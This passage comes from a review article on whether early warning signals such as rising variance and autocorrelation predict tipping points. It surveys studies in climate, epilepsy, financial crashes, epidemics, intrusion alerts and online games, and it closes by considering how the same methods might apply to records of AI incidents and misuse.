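Simple climate models often have tipping points, but the most detailed models show them less often. In a systematic search of detailed models, only a minority showed an abrupt shift in any given part of the climate system, mostly in the scenario with the highest emissions. Rietkerk and colleagues suggest that stabilising processes missing from the simple models may prevent tipping, but acknowledge that the detailed models may be too stable. They conclude that researchers should test directly whether a tipping point exists instead of inferring it from the warning signals.

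They also created false signals from pure noise. When the number of data points grew over time, variance rose and autocorrelation fell. When they averaged an increasing number of series, variance fell and autocorrelation rose. The rough check proposed by Smith and colleagues would have caught both problems, because the two indicators moved in opposite directions each time.

It would have missed the third, in which the underlying series stayed low for the first half and then climbed steadily, but the record included only values above a fixed limit. Variance, autocorrelation and the recovery measure all rose significantly, the pattern analysts usually find most convincing. An AI incident database that lists only cases serious enough for someone to notice could produce the same pattern without any loss of stability.

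Weather can also distort the signals. Dakos and colleagues point out that the Amazon has had three "1-in-100-year" droughts since 2005, which violates the assumption that disturbances are small and unrelated. They suggest also calculating the indicators for the driver, in this case rainfall. If autocorrelation is rising in the rainfall too, that may explain the rise in the forest. But this check requires a driver that is independent of the system, and the Amazon forest produces part of its own rain.

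Rietkerk and colleagues don't think any of this is a reason to delay cutting emissions. They argue that precaution is justified even without a reliable warning when the possible outcome is catastrophic.

### Seizures and depression

Epilepsy should be a favourable case, because seizures recur and the recordings are extremely detailed. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients. The recordings covered 105 seizures and about 1,650 brain sites, sampled 200 times a second. Long stretches without seizures served as controls.

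Wilkat and colleagues compared the four hours before a seizure with the rest of the recording at each site, then repeated the comparison with shorter periods. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the intervals between seizures 19 times, and a site passed only if its real result was stronger than all 19 shuffled results. About one site in seven passed, but at most of those sites variance and autocorrelation were lower before a seizure, which suggests speeding up rather than slowing down. After further checks, only two or three patients showed slowing down, at 1–2% of their sites.

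Both indicators rose and fell strongly over the day, in step with sleeping and waking. Increases that could look like warnings of a seizure also occurred when no seizure was near. Earlier studies that selected data from around seizures may have missed this.

Researchers can predict seizures to some extent, but apparently not with the generic indicators. According to Wilkat and colleagues, three decades of research have identified other predictors, and they consider changes in large networks across the brain more promising. They suspect that a loss of stability at a threshold is too simple an explanation of how seizures begin, and mention noise-induced and rate-induced tipping as alternatives.

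Early results on depression were more encouraging. In 2014, Ingrid van de Leemput, Scheffer and colleagues analysed records in which healthy people and patients repeatedly rated their own emotions. People whose ratings had higher autocorrelation and variance were more likely to shift later into or out of depression. In a published reply, Elisabeth Bos and Peter de Jonge objected that the study compared different people, whereas the theory concerns changes within one person. Someone whose moods have always been slow to pass would have high autocorrelation without being near any threshold.

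Marieke Wichers and colleagues later followed one man for months while he reduced his antidepressants, and reported that the warning signs increased before he relapsed. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers a single patient with a known outcome, so the prosecutor's fallacy applies.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the method answer that many of the failures come from systems that don't meet the theory's assumptions. Dakos and colleagues list the usual violations: conditions that change too fast, extreme events, several drivers acting at once and too little data. The successful yeast and lake experiments fit this explanation, because the researchers knew the feedback, controlled the driver and changed it gradually.

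The lake data of O'Brien and colleagues partly test this reply, because the study separated likely critical transitions from other shifts. The indicators still performed poorly. A defender could reasonably respond that the classification was a best guess from observations, as O'Brien and colleagues say themselves, and that many individual kinds of plankton may not take part in the slowdown. But the signals were meant to give warning without a model, and that advantage shrinks as users need more knowledge to pick the right system and variable. O'Brien and colleagues ask whether the signals can add any insight beyond the model itself once someone has built one to tune them.

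The defenders' other main argument is that more frequent measurements would help. Gsell told Wageningen University's magazine, Resource (2017), that she expects ecologists to be able to predict shifts in future. She added that her study had to rely on measurements taken weekly or every two weeks. Algae reproduce within days, so a monthly average blends several generations. This probably explains why autocorrelation in some of her records was low or negative.

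The other studies support this argument only in part. In the beehive study, going from daily to 20-minute data improved the scores for variance and the mean but lowered the score for autocorrelation. Gsell and colleagues found no relationship between sampling interval and failure, although they could compare only fortnightly with monthly data. The epilepsy recordings were very dense, but the indicators still failed. Complete platform logs would remove one obstacle to detecting a shift in AI misuse, but an operator would still need to know whether misuse can undergo a critical transition at all.

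Scheffer now makes a more modest claim for the signals. He told Resource that nobody can ever predict a shift, because chance plays a part, and that his group now speaks of "indicators of resilience" to avoid misunderstandings. Dakos and colleagues suggest a use that doesn't require predicting an event. Managers could use the indicators to compare similar ecosystems and give priority to the ones that recover most slowly.

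This more modest use may well be better, but it is harder to test because a correct signal need not be followed by a collapse. Proverbio and colleagues considered it for the beehives but decided against it because all colonies become more fragile as winter approaches. A sign of declining resilience could therefore be correct for every hive without helping the beekeeper decide which ones to treat.

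## Results in financial markets

Markets avoid many of the problems that weakened the tests in lakes and beehives. Exchanges record every trade, daily index values go back more than a century, and the dates of major crashes are well known. Markets also have strong feedbacks. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) describes one that arises when people trade bitcoin with borrowed money. If the price falls far enough, the exchange automatically sells the positions of traders who can no longer cover their losses. These sales push the price down further and trigger more forced sales. On 10 October 2025, such a cascade closed more than $19 billion of positions within a few hours.

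The feedback alone doesn't show that the market was near a threshold. The cascade followed an unexpected announcement of 100% US tariffs on Chinese imports, so borrowing may have amplified an outside shock. The market may instead have been losing stability for some time before the news triggered the cascade. There would have been a slow approach to the threshold to detect only in the second case.

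Economists often model the logarithm of a price as a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the last. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, point out that this raises a further difficulty, because a random walk has no equilibrium to return to and so its recovery rate is already zero. Subtracting a smooth trend creates an apparent equilibrium, but the smoothing itself produces much of the recovery towards it. With the 10-day smoothing that Diks and colleagues used, a pure random walk would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.8, which is within the range of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 that they measured before the 1987 crash.

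### Rising variance in stock indices

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, studied three US indices (the Dow Jones, S&P 500 and NASDAQ) and two European ones (the DAX and FTSE). They analysed the crashes of 2000 and 2008 in all five indices, the 1987 crash in the US indices and the 1929 crash in the Dow. For each crash, they took about four years of daily data ending at the market's peak, removed the trend and calculated the indicators in 500-day windows. They then calculated Kendall's tau for each indicator over the last 250 days.

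Autocorrelation had a weak trend or none before each crash, while variance generally rose strongly. The Dow results held for a wide range of settings, and the rise in variance was stronger than in nearly all the surrogates.

To look for false alarms, Guttal and colleagues searched 115 years of Dow data for every period in which tau exceeded 0.9. They found 16 and classed nine as warnings and seven as false alarms. The count of nine is generous, because one of these periods ended more than two years before the 1929 crash and another preceded a crisis in Israel in 1983. The warning before the dot-com crash of 2000 began more than four years early, too soon to be much help in deciding when to sell.

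Variance still carried some information about crashes. Based on the dates the researchers list, the alarm was on for about 22 of the 115 years, and each of the four major crashes came during an alarm or within two weeks of one. If alarms and crashes were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 0.1%, but the researchers already knew the crash dates when they set the cutoff.

Part of the rise in variance that Guttal and colleagues found before each crash may reflect the preceding boom, so the rise in the index itself might have contained the same information. They describe using the closing values of the indices, whereas Diks and colleagues used logarithms, which track percentage changes. If an index doubles while its typical percentage moves stay the same, the variance of its closing values quadruples. An effect of the boom would also fit Guttal and colleagues' findings that the false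 alarms came during lesser-known bull markets and that volatility, which they calculated from percentage returns, did not rise consistently before some of the crashes.

Their own explanation is that random disturbances gradually became stronger. As derived earlier, larger disturbances raise variance but leave autocorrelation unchanged. A crash would then be a noise-induced transition with a warning, because the noise increases beforehand. In their model of a market with two stable states, doubling the variance of the disturbances from 0.5 to 1 makes chance escapes about 90 times as frequent, by the usual approximation, even though the threshold is no closer.

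If the disturbances are strong but don't grow, even this sign is missing. Guttal and colleagues simulated 5,000 crashes in a model of traders who copy each other's optimism or pessimism, and no indicator rose consistently beforehand.

Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis (2020) found the same combination of signs in cryptocurrency prices. In *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, they report that the standard deviation of prices rose around the boom and bust of 2017–18, but autocorrelation only fluctuated around a high value.

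### A stricter test of four crises

Diks and colleagues examined the Black Monday crash of October 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. For 2008, they analysed two measures of market stress alongside the S&P 500: the TED spread, which is the gap between the interest rates on loans between banks and on US government debt, and the VIX, which measures how volatile traders expect the S&P 500 to be over the next month.

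They analysed the last 200 and the last 500 trading days before each crisis, with windows half as long. For comparison, they made 1,000 surrogates by drawing daily returns at random and adding them up. The table gives the resulting p-values.

| Crisis and series | Autocorrelation, 200 days | Autocorrelation, 500 days | Standard deviation, 200 days | Standard deviation, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
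| Black Monday, S&P 500 | 0.045 | 0.838 | 0.309 | 0.439 |
| Asian crisis, Hang Seng | 0.668 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 0.222 |
| Dot-com crash, NASDAQ | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.062 | 0.683 |
| 2008 crisis, S&P 500 | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.948 | 0.052 |
| 2008 crisis, TED spread | 0.193 | 0.702 | 0.974 | 0.331 |
| 2008 crisis, VIX | 0.872 | 0.825 | 0.971 | 0.710 |

For the first two indicators, only the rise in autocorrelation before Black Monday is significant at the 5% level, and it disappears in the longer sample. Diks and colleagues also tested a third indicator, for 36 tests in all. About two of the 36 p-values should fall below 5% by chance, and two did. The second, from the third indicator, was a false signal caused by a change in how the values were distributed.

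None of the increases in standard deviation is significant either. Diks and colleagues don't think this contradicts Guttal and colleagues' findings, because the two teams chose different crises, windows and significance tests. In the S&P 500 before 2008, for example, the p-value for rising standard deviation is 0.948 over 200 days and 0.052 over 500, so the evidence depends on looking back over years rather than months.

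### Currencies measured every few seconds

Daily data might be too coarse for markets that react in seconds. Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, tested this on the exchange rates of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the yen. The data covered 1995 to early 2010 for the dollar and mid-2008 to 2009 for the franc, with prices sampled every 15 or 30 seconds in the main analysis. They counted a signal only when autocorrelation, variance and the strength of slow fluctuations all rose significantly at the same time and ended at high values.

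Early warning signals appeared up to three days before the dollar's sharpest fall against the yen, on 6 October 2008. When Wen and colleagues sampled the data less often, most signals became unreliable at intervals longer than two to five minutes. They conclude that some negative results in the literature come from data that are too sparse. However, they had no independent list of true warnings, so they treated the signals in the densest data as correct. The test therefore shows that signals change with the sampling interval, but not that the signals missing from the sparser data were true warnings.

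Wen and colleagues also checked whether signals in each indicator preceded the largest 5% of price moves. Large moves were 1.73 to 11.93 times as likely after a recent signal as without one. The lowest ratio was for autocorrelation in the franc, and the highest for variance in the dollar from 2005 to 2010. In two of the nine combinations of indicator and dataset, fewer than one signal in ten preceded a large move.

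These results are probably too favourable. Wen and colleagues tuned the settings on the same data they used to test the signals, and they made their surrogates by shuffling, which overstates significance. Large price moves also tend to cluster, so high variance would predict more of them even with no threshold nearby. A fair test would compare the signals with the size of the previous day's price move.

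### Seven bitcoin crashes

Garcia Seuma first looked for critical slowing down before the crash of October 2025. The price showed almost no sign of it, but autocorrelation rose in the measures of borrowing and order flow. This made sense because forced sales drive these crashes. In the crash of August 2024, however, autocorrelation rose in the price but not in most of the other measures.

Garcia Seuma extended the analysis to seven crashes between 2022 and 2025, using 39 combinations of settings for each. Price autocorrelation rose significantly under at least two thirds of the combinations in five crashes, but under at most a tenth in the other two. Those two followed sudden tariff news. The April 2025 crash also involved tariffs, but traders knew the announcement date in advance, and autocorrelation rose.

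It seems plausible that a market slows down only when it has time to absorb bad news before a crash, but Garcia Seuma drew this distinction after seeing the results and calls it a hypothesis. It is also unclear how often price autocorrelation rises this consistently when no crash follows.

Garcia Seuma compared crashes with ordinary periods for another sign, the variance of the balance between aggressive buying and selling. This variance *fell* before all six crashes with usable data but showed no general tendency to fall across 300 ordinary periods. But two of the six declines were within the ordinary range, so this sign is too weak to warn of individual crashes. The variance of price rose before nearly every crash, but Garcia Seuma considers this uninformative because it also rises in ordinary conditions.

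### Retail herding in Korea

*The Physics of Price Discovery* (Kang, 2026) tested the indicators on a change in how a market works rather than on a crash. The data covered about 2,200 Korean stocks over 1,259 trading days from January 2020 to February 2025. Purchases by institutions such as funds normally push prices up, but this effect sometimes turned negative, and Kang counted 163 such regime changes. The warning score combined the variance and autocorrelation of private investors' net purchases, calculated over 20 days.

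The score was hardly better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.504 for changes within 5 days, 0.510 within 10 days and 0.560 within 20 days. At the best threshold for 20 days, 88% of warnings were right and the score missed no changes, but a constant warning would have done about as well because a change came about every eight trading days.

Kang's explanation is that herding starts too suddenly for warning signs to build up. Private investors' surges of trading were mostly panic selling, and each surge seemed to trigger slightly more than one other on average, which would make the process explosive. This explanation may be right, but the estimate is very unstable. When Kang resampled the surges, it was typically about 0.5 further surges per surge. The lack of warning signs may also be due to the 20-day windows, which usually contain two or three regime changes and so can't isolate the approach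 to any one of them.

### Bubbles that grow faster and faster

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, looks for warnings mainly in the price itself. In an ordinary boom with exponential growth, the price rises by a constant percentage per day. In Sornette's model of a bubble, the percentage itself increases, because rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, describe the model as a combination of economic theory, research on herding and the physics of phase transitions. It is known as the *log-periodic power law*, and its usual form is

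ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m · cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ).

Here p is the price and t_c is the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end. B is negative and m is between 0 and 1, so growth speeds up as t_c approaches. Ignoring the last term, if m is 0.5 and the price is rising by 0.1% a day 400 days before t_c, it will rise by 0.2% a day at 100 days and 0.4% at 25 days. The last term adds waves that become shorter as t_c approaches. If ω is about 9, their peaks might come 400, 200, 100 and 50 days before t_c.

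Financial bubbles do not always become more volatile before they crash. Sornette, Cauwels and Smilyanov (2018), in *Can we use volatility to diagnose financial bubbles?*, examined 40 well-known bubbles and found that volatility would not have been a useful predictor of the crashes. About two thirds of the crashes followed a period of lower volatility. However, BloombergQuint's *There's Reason in Low-Volatility Paranoia* (2017) mentions researchers who link bubbles with high volatility.

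The model's forecasting record is hard to judge. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, says that his group issued warnings before the US housing peak of 2006 and major falls in Chinese shares. The housing forecast dates from June 2005, so it wasn't fitted to a known crash. His group also ran a Financial Bubble Experiment from 2009, recording forecasts before the outcomes were known. This is the right kind of test, but the essay names only successes and gives no count of failed warnings. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, cautions that bubbles are extremely rare and that history can therefore mislead, which makes a few correct forecasts weak evidence.

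The main criticism of the model is that it fits too easily, so a close fit is no evidence that a collapse is coming. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tests the model on artificial data and simulated computer networks. When the data followed the model, it estimated the critical time to within about six steps, even 400 steps ahead. But it also explained at least 99.6% of the variation in smooth curves without any warning pattern, including an S-curve that levels off without collapsing.

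Supporters' own examples raise the same doubt. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) counts the 2020 pandemic crash among the model's successes, although the virus came from outside the market. The problem would be at least as serious for AI misuse, because adoption of new technologies often follows an S-curve. Misuse reports that only tracked adoption could fit the model almost perfectly and then level off.

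### When people react to the warning

Diks and colleagues describe traders as "atoms that can think". Traders, unlike lakes, can respond to a forecast of collapse. If they hear that a crash is coming, they may sell at once and cause it, or they may reduce their borrowing, which could prevent it.

Reactions to a warning distort the record of how well it works. Suppose a monitor correctly identifies ten dangerous periods, and traders or regulators respond in time to prevent six crashes. The record will show four correct warnings and six false alarms, although all ten were justified. If a warning causes a panic in a stable market, it will appear in the record as a success. One remedy is to register warnings privately before publishing any, so that researchers can see what happens when nobody reacts.

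Traders may also eliminate slow recovery by trading on it. If a price reliably took a week to recover from every dip, traders could profit by buying during the dip, and their purchases would speed up the recovery. Larger swings don't offer the same easy profit, because they don't reveal which way the price will move next. This might help explain why variance has risen before crashes more often than autocorrelation has, although none of these studies tested it. Misusers who learn which patterns attract attention have a similar reason to change them.

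In systems like these, a rise in variance alone is better evidence of growing risk than of an approaching tipping point. It may justify measures that limit losses whatever the cause, such as reducing borrowing in a market or lowering transfer limits on a payment service.

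## Warnings from counts of events: epidemics, cyberattacks and online behaviour

Frauds, infections and cyberattacks are separate events that analysts can only count, unlike a share price or a temperature, which has a value at every moment. Counts need their own theory because their variance depends on their average, even in a system that is not losing stability. But where one event can cause others, as an infection can, the feedback is easy to identify and theory gives the exact threshold.

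### Why growth raises variance

The basic model for counts is the *Poisson process*, in which events happen independently at a certain rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. If a platform receives an average of 20 misuse reports a month, the variance is also 20. If its user base then quadruples, the mean and variance both rise to 80. Subtracting the trend removes the rise in the mean but not the rise in the variance.

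Dividing the variance by the mean removes the effect, because this ratio, the *index of dispersion*, is 1 for a Poisson process at any steady rate. The coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean, overcorrects and falls from 22% to 11% as the platform grows. The same reports could therefore appear to have become more variable, less variable or neither, depending on the indicator.

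A variance-to-mean ratio above 1 shows that events cluster, but clusters have many ordinary causes. If a platform gets an average of 30 reports on each working day and 10 on each weekend day, the ratio for daily counts is about 4.4. If exactly three users report every incident on the day it happens, the ratio is 3. Analysts have to remove such patterns before they treat a high ratio as a warning.

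### Events that trigger other events

In a *self-exciting process*, each event can trigger others. For example, one fraudster's success may lead others to copy the method, or a shared tool may make a series of attacks possible. Such a process has a base rate m of spontaneous events and a branching ratio n, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. A spontaneous event triggers n others on average, these trigger n² more, and so on. If n is below 1, each spontaneous event leads to an average of 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) events, counting the original event, so the mean rate of all events is m/(1 − n).

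The variance grows faster than the mean because whole families of events arrive together. Over a window much longer than a family lasts, the ratio of variance to mean equals the average squared family size divided by the average family size. If the number of events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the average squared size is 1/(1 − n)³, so the ratio is 1/(1 − n)².

The table assumes 10 spontaneous events a week and exponentially distributed delays, averaging one week, between an event and those it triggers.

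| Branching ratio n | Events per week | Variance/mean, long windows | Variance/mean, four-week windows | Variance/mean, long windows, 5% of events reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 6.0 |

The ratio can show whether growth is bringing the system closer to its threshold. Suppose n is 0.5 and the number of frauds doubles. If this is because twice as many people are starting frauds on their own, the system is no closer and the ratio stays at 4. If it is because the method has become easier to copy, n has risen to 0.75, the system is closer to its threshold, and the ratio rises to 16.

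A self-exciting process also slows down near the threshold. After a random surge, the excess fades at a rate proportional to 1 − n, so it takes five times as long to fade at n = 0.9 as at n = 0.5. Families then outlast a four-week window, which is why the ratios in the four-week column are so much lower. At n = 0.9, an analyst would need windows of about two years to see a ratio of 90, and several such windows to estimate it.

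At n = 1, each event triggers one more on average, and the mean rate keeps climbing as long as spontaneous events keep arriving. When n is above 1, a family of events can grow exponentially until it runs out of targets or imitators, although many families still die out by chance, including about 69% of them at n = 1.2.

This is the closest theoretical model of how misuse spreads. It has an identified feedback, and its control parameter n could change slowly as tools become easier to use or detection weakens. The threshold corresponds to the transcritical bifurcation described earlier rather than a fold, so the level of the series rises visibly as n approaches it. In this simple model, pushing n back below 1 ends the spread. Misuse would need a further feedback, such as profits that pay for better tools, to persist after the conditions that favoured it had gone.

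The ratio of variance to mean does not measure the branching ratio n reliably when events differ greatly in how many others they trigger. Suppose one event in 100 goes viral and triggers 50 others, while the rest trigger none. Then n is 0.5, but the ratio of variance to mean is 101, about the same as for n = 0.9 in the table.

Incomplete reporting has the opposite effect. If each event has an independent 5% chance of being reported, the part of the ratio above 1 shrinks to 5% of its true size. Better reporting can therefore look like an approaching threshold. At n = 0.8, increasing reporting from 5% to 10% raises the ratio from 2.2 to 3.4, even though the events haven't changed.

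### Epidemics with imperfect reports

Epidemiologists have studied this threshold the longest. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects in a population without immunity. A disease can cause a large outbreak once R₀ rises above 1 and dies out if R₀ falls below 1.

Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020) showed in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data* that whether variance rises or falls before a transition depends on what is counted. In their main simulation, R₀ fell steadily from 5 to 0 over 500 days in a population of 10,000. As the disease approached elimination, the variance in the number of people currently infected rose, as expected from critical slowing down, but the variance in the number of new cases fell. Each trend distinguished the declining disease from a stable one almost perfectly. The AUC was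 near 1 for current infections and near 0 for new cases, so anyone looking for rising variance in daily case reports would have misread them.

New cases roughly follow a Poisson process, so their variance rises and falls with their mean. The variance therefore falls before elimination and rises before an outbreak. Southall and colleagues point out that the rise before an outbreak looks like critical slowing down but may simply result from having more cases to count.

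They also examined the underlying rate of new infections, which does show critical slowing down near the threshold. They estimated this rate from case reports with a 30-day moving average. Its variance rose before the transition, but it was badly wrong early in each decline. When vaccination drove the decline, even the true rate showed only a slight rise in variance just before the threshold. For misuse, reports of new frauds correspond to new cases, and the number of active fraudsters, which nobody can observe directly, corresponds to the number of people infected.

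These simulations assumed that every case was reported. Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018) simulated imperfect reporting in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*. Their simulated disease entered a population of one million from outside about once a week. R₀ rose from 0 to 1 over 20 years in 1,000 runs and stayed at 0 in another 1,000. They then grouped the cases by week or month, removed up to 99.6% of them and added random reporting errors.

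The mean and the variance were the most reliable indicators. Both had an AUC close to 1 even when very few cases were reported, unless the errors were extremely clustered. The ratio of variance to mean also worked well under most conditions, as long as at least about 5% of cases were reported. Autocorrelation was less robust. In weekly data on a disease with a one-week infectious period, its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.83 when reporting fell from 100% to 4.7%. The coefficient of variation and skewness worked only under particular conditions, so Brett and colleagues consider them unreliable.

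Autocorrelation also performed poorly when the counting interval was shorter than the infectious period and few cases were reported. Brett and colleagues suspect this is because successive infections in a chain then rarely fall into consecutive counts. For misuse, the counting interval should probably be at least as long as it takes one offender to copy another.

The extremely clustered errors resemble those of a database that usually records nothing and occasionally adds a large batch. With ten real cases a week and 10% reporting, such a database would record no cases in about 95% of weeks. Every indicator performed poorly when such data were grouped by month, but the mean and variance still had AUCs above 0.85 in weekly data. Brett and colleagues think reports of an emerging disease are unlikely to be this erratic, but an AI incident database might come closer if its editors add old cases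 in batches.

The mean and variance hold up best when reporting is poor, but they cannot be used to distinguish contagion from ordinary growth, because both are proportional to the number of cases arriving from outside. Brett and colleagues held that number constant. If it doubled while R₀ stayed the same, both indicators would double and raise a false alarm. Autocorrelation and the ratio of variance to mean don't depend on the number of outside cases, and Brett and colleagues acknowledge that these indicators may do better when that number is uncertain. A later analysis by O'Dea and Drake, which Southall and colleagues describe, rated the mean and variance as poor indicators.

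### Outbreaks outside the computer

In *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022) describe empirical studies of slowing down in disease data as scarce. The COVID-19 pandemic made more tests possible, because the same disease returned in many countries within a few months.

Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, examined ten countries and regions where COVID-19 returned between June and August 2020. They chose places with good data and mostly used estimates of active cases rather than new cases. They then grouped the places by how well each met the theory's assumptions, mainly that the reproduction number rises slowly and that random fluctuations are roughly normally distributed. The table gives AUCs for two ways of removing the trend.

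| Indicator | Six places closer to the assumptions | Four other places |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.67 and 0.71 | 0.20 and 0.09 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.53 and 0.52 | 0.50 and 0.28 |

Variance was moderately useful in the first group but misleading in the second, where it tended to fall before the disease returned. Proverbio and colleagues think this was partly because variance was still falling after the first wave. Autocorrelation was hardly better than guessing, even in the first group.

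A health agency could not have relied on this division at the time, because Proverbio and colleagues measured how fast the reproduction number rose up to the date of re-emergence, which they knew only afterwards. An agency watching the variance in June 2020 would not have known whether its country was in the group where rising variance was a warning.

The lead times were also short. The longest was five days, in Luxembourg, which was testing more than 70,000 people a week in a population of about 600,000. Proverbio and colleagues dated each re-emergence to the first day on which the reproduction number was almost certainly above 1, so the number may have crossed 1 earlier. They also counted a signal as correct if it came up to five days after this date. The AUCs therefore partly measure how well the indicators recognised a wave that had already begun.

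O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness for 24 countries. The combination could predict rapid increases in cases, but its reliability varied between waves depending on the degree of critical slowing down.

Some waves may have given little warning because they involved no loss of stability. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025) explain in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals* that the *effective* reproduction number, which accounts for immunity, can fall below 1 simply because too few people are left to infect. Similarly, a scam may peak when few easy victims are left. Looker and colleagues note that indicators have repeatedly anticipated this kind of crossing too, and they consider the method a useful addition to epidemic models.

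Slower outbreaks may allow much earlier warnings. Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, trained a detector on simulated epidemics that gave four years' warning of the return of mumps in England in the mid-2000s. Mumps returned gradually and in many places, so the detector had far more data than a single COVID-19 wave provides. But this was a known outbreak, so the prosecutor's fallacy applies here too.

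### Dense records of online activity

Computer systems can record every event to the second, which avoids much of the uncertainty in case reports. An intrusion detection system (IDS) raises an alert whenever network traffic looks suspicious. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) analysed 251 million such alerts, collected over about two months from a US university's network.

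In a random 1% sample of the alerts, a self-exciting model fitted better than a Poisson process with either a constant or a changing rate. Self-excitation was clearest when Gurjar and Camp counted alerts in bins of one to two minutes, and it faded quickly as they lengthened the bins to 15 minutes. In the full dataset, self-excitation was much weaker, and the alerts looked more like a Poisson process with a smoothly changing rate.

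We would expect longer bins to have this effect. When a bin is longer than the delay between an event and those it triggers, they all fall into the same bin and their order is lost. The extra variance remains, but a changing event rate can explain it as well as triggering can. The difference between the sample and the full dataset is more puzzling, because discarding 99% of events should make triggering harder to detect. A burst of alerts within a minute may also come from one automated scan rather than from attackers copying each other. Copying between people takes longer, so it might show up in daily or weekly counts.

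Gurjar and Camp also trained a model to predict whether the smoothed number of alerts would exceed its 95th percentile within the next 30 minutes. The model used the current level, the latest change and the recent volatility, and its AUC was about 0.997 or higher for every class of alert. This score overstates how well the model warns of new surges, because the test included minutes in which a surge was already under way and the model only had to predict that it would continue. A fairer test would use only minutes below the threshold. The paper is also inconsistent about whether volatility adds much. Gurjar and Camp call the current level the dominant predictor in the text, but credit the changes over time in the caption of a results table.

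A study of students has a different problem, which is that it lacks a comparison group. In *Early warning signals appear long before dropping out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.67 million attempts at mathematics problems by 9,401 students on an online learning platform. They tracked each student's scores relative to the average for each problem, and issued a warning when one of six indicators moved more than two standard deviations from its running average at least twice in a row. By this rule, 88.2% of the students showed warning signs.

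Saqr and colleagues describe their dataset as consisting of students who dropped out, so they did not measure false alarms among students who stayed. If the rule also flagged 80% of the students who stayed, a warning would carry almost no information. They identify as possible false positives the 14.5% of students whose warnings all came in the first half of their records, and say these students did not later drop out, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the data.

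Saqr and colleagues also argue that warnings were concentrated towards the end of a student's record, since 77.7% came in the second half. But the indicators needed a window of 50 problems, and the average student solved 178. If no warnings were possible during the first 50 problems, about 70% would fall in the second half even if they were spread evenly over the remaining problems. The last quarter also had slightly fewer warnings than the third, which doesn't fit a steady build-up towards dropping out.

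The study of r/place is much stronger on both counts. On this shared canvas, each Reddit user could change the colour of one pixel every five minutes, and communities organised to draw pictures, defend them and take over others. In the 2022 event, 10.4 million participants made 160 million changes over three and a half days. In *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2026) trained a system on data from this event to estimate how long a picture has left before it changes abruptly.

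Falmagne and colleagues counted a transition when more than 35% of a picture's pixels differed from their usual colours over the previous three hours, and this share was at least six times its recent average. The trained system caught half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false-positive rate of 3.6% and an AUC of 0.835. For transitions within six hours, the AUC fell to 0.698. The system clearly beat variance, autocorrelation and the rate of recovery. Variance was the best of those three. When the system was trained on the 2022 event and tested on the 2023 event, its performance fell only slightly.

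The test included pictures that were never overrun, and Falmagne and colleagues kept each picture's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. They also excluded moments when a picture was already unstable. The definition of a transition requires a calm period beforehand, and early versions of the system had learned to recognise that calm instead of real warning signs.

Much of the system's advantage came from detailed information about the game. It used 24 variables, most with a seven-hour history, including the share of changes that were attacks, the number of new users and the complexity of the picture. Slowing down was a strong sign that a transition was very near, while a milder speeding up sometimes came earlier. In a simple model of the game, Falmagne and colleagues found slowing down when the defence gradually weakened and speeding up when attacks increased. A detector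 designed to find only one of these patterns would miss some transitions.

Some of the 20-minute warnings may have come after an attack had already started, though they would still be useful if defenders could respond in time. The transitions also included temporary spikes, where the defenders later restored their picture, so the results don't show how well the system predicts lasting shifts, which matter most for policy.

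Even with such dense data, the system did no better than guessing at the 20-minute range for 27% of transitions, perhaps because the attackers had no plan to detect. If 1% of moments came within 20 minutes of a transition, then with a false-positive rate of 3.6%, only about 12% of warnings would be right.

The system learned from 1.53 million labelled moments in 6,289 pictures. An AI developer with complete logs might have data as dense as this, but it would also need many past shifts, identified by a consistent rule.

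## What AI incident and misuse records can show

No published study appears to have looked for rising variance or autocorrelation in real records of AI incidents or misuse. The closest is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applies disease surveillance methods to incidents involving driverless cars and deepfakes. These methods locate a shift after it has happened. The paper also checks how closely such records follow the events behind them, which few studies do. That matters here because the accuracy of the records limits the reliability of any warning signal drawn from them.

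### What each record counts

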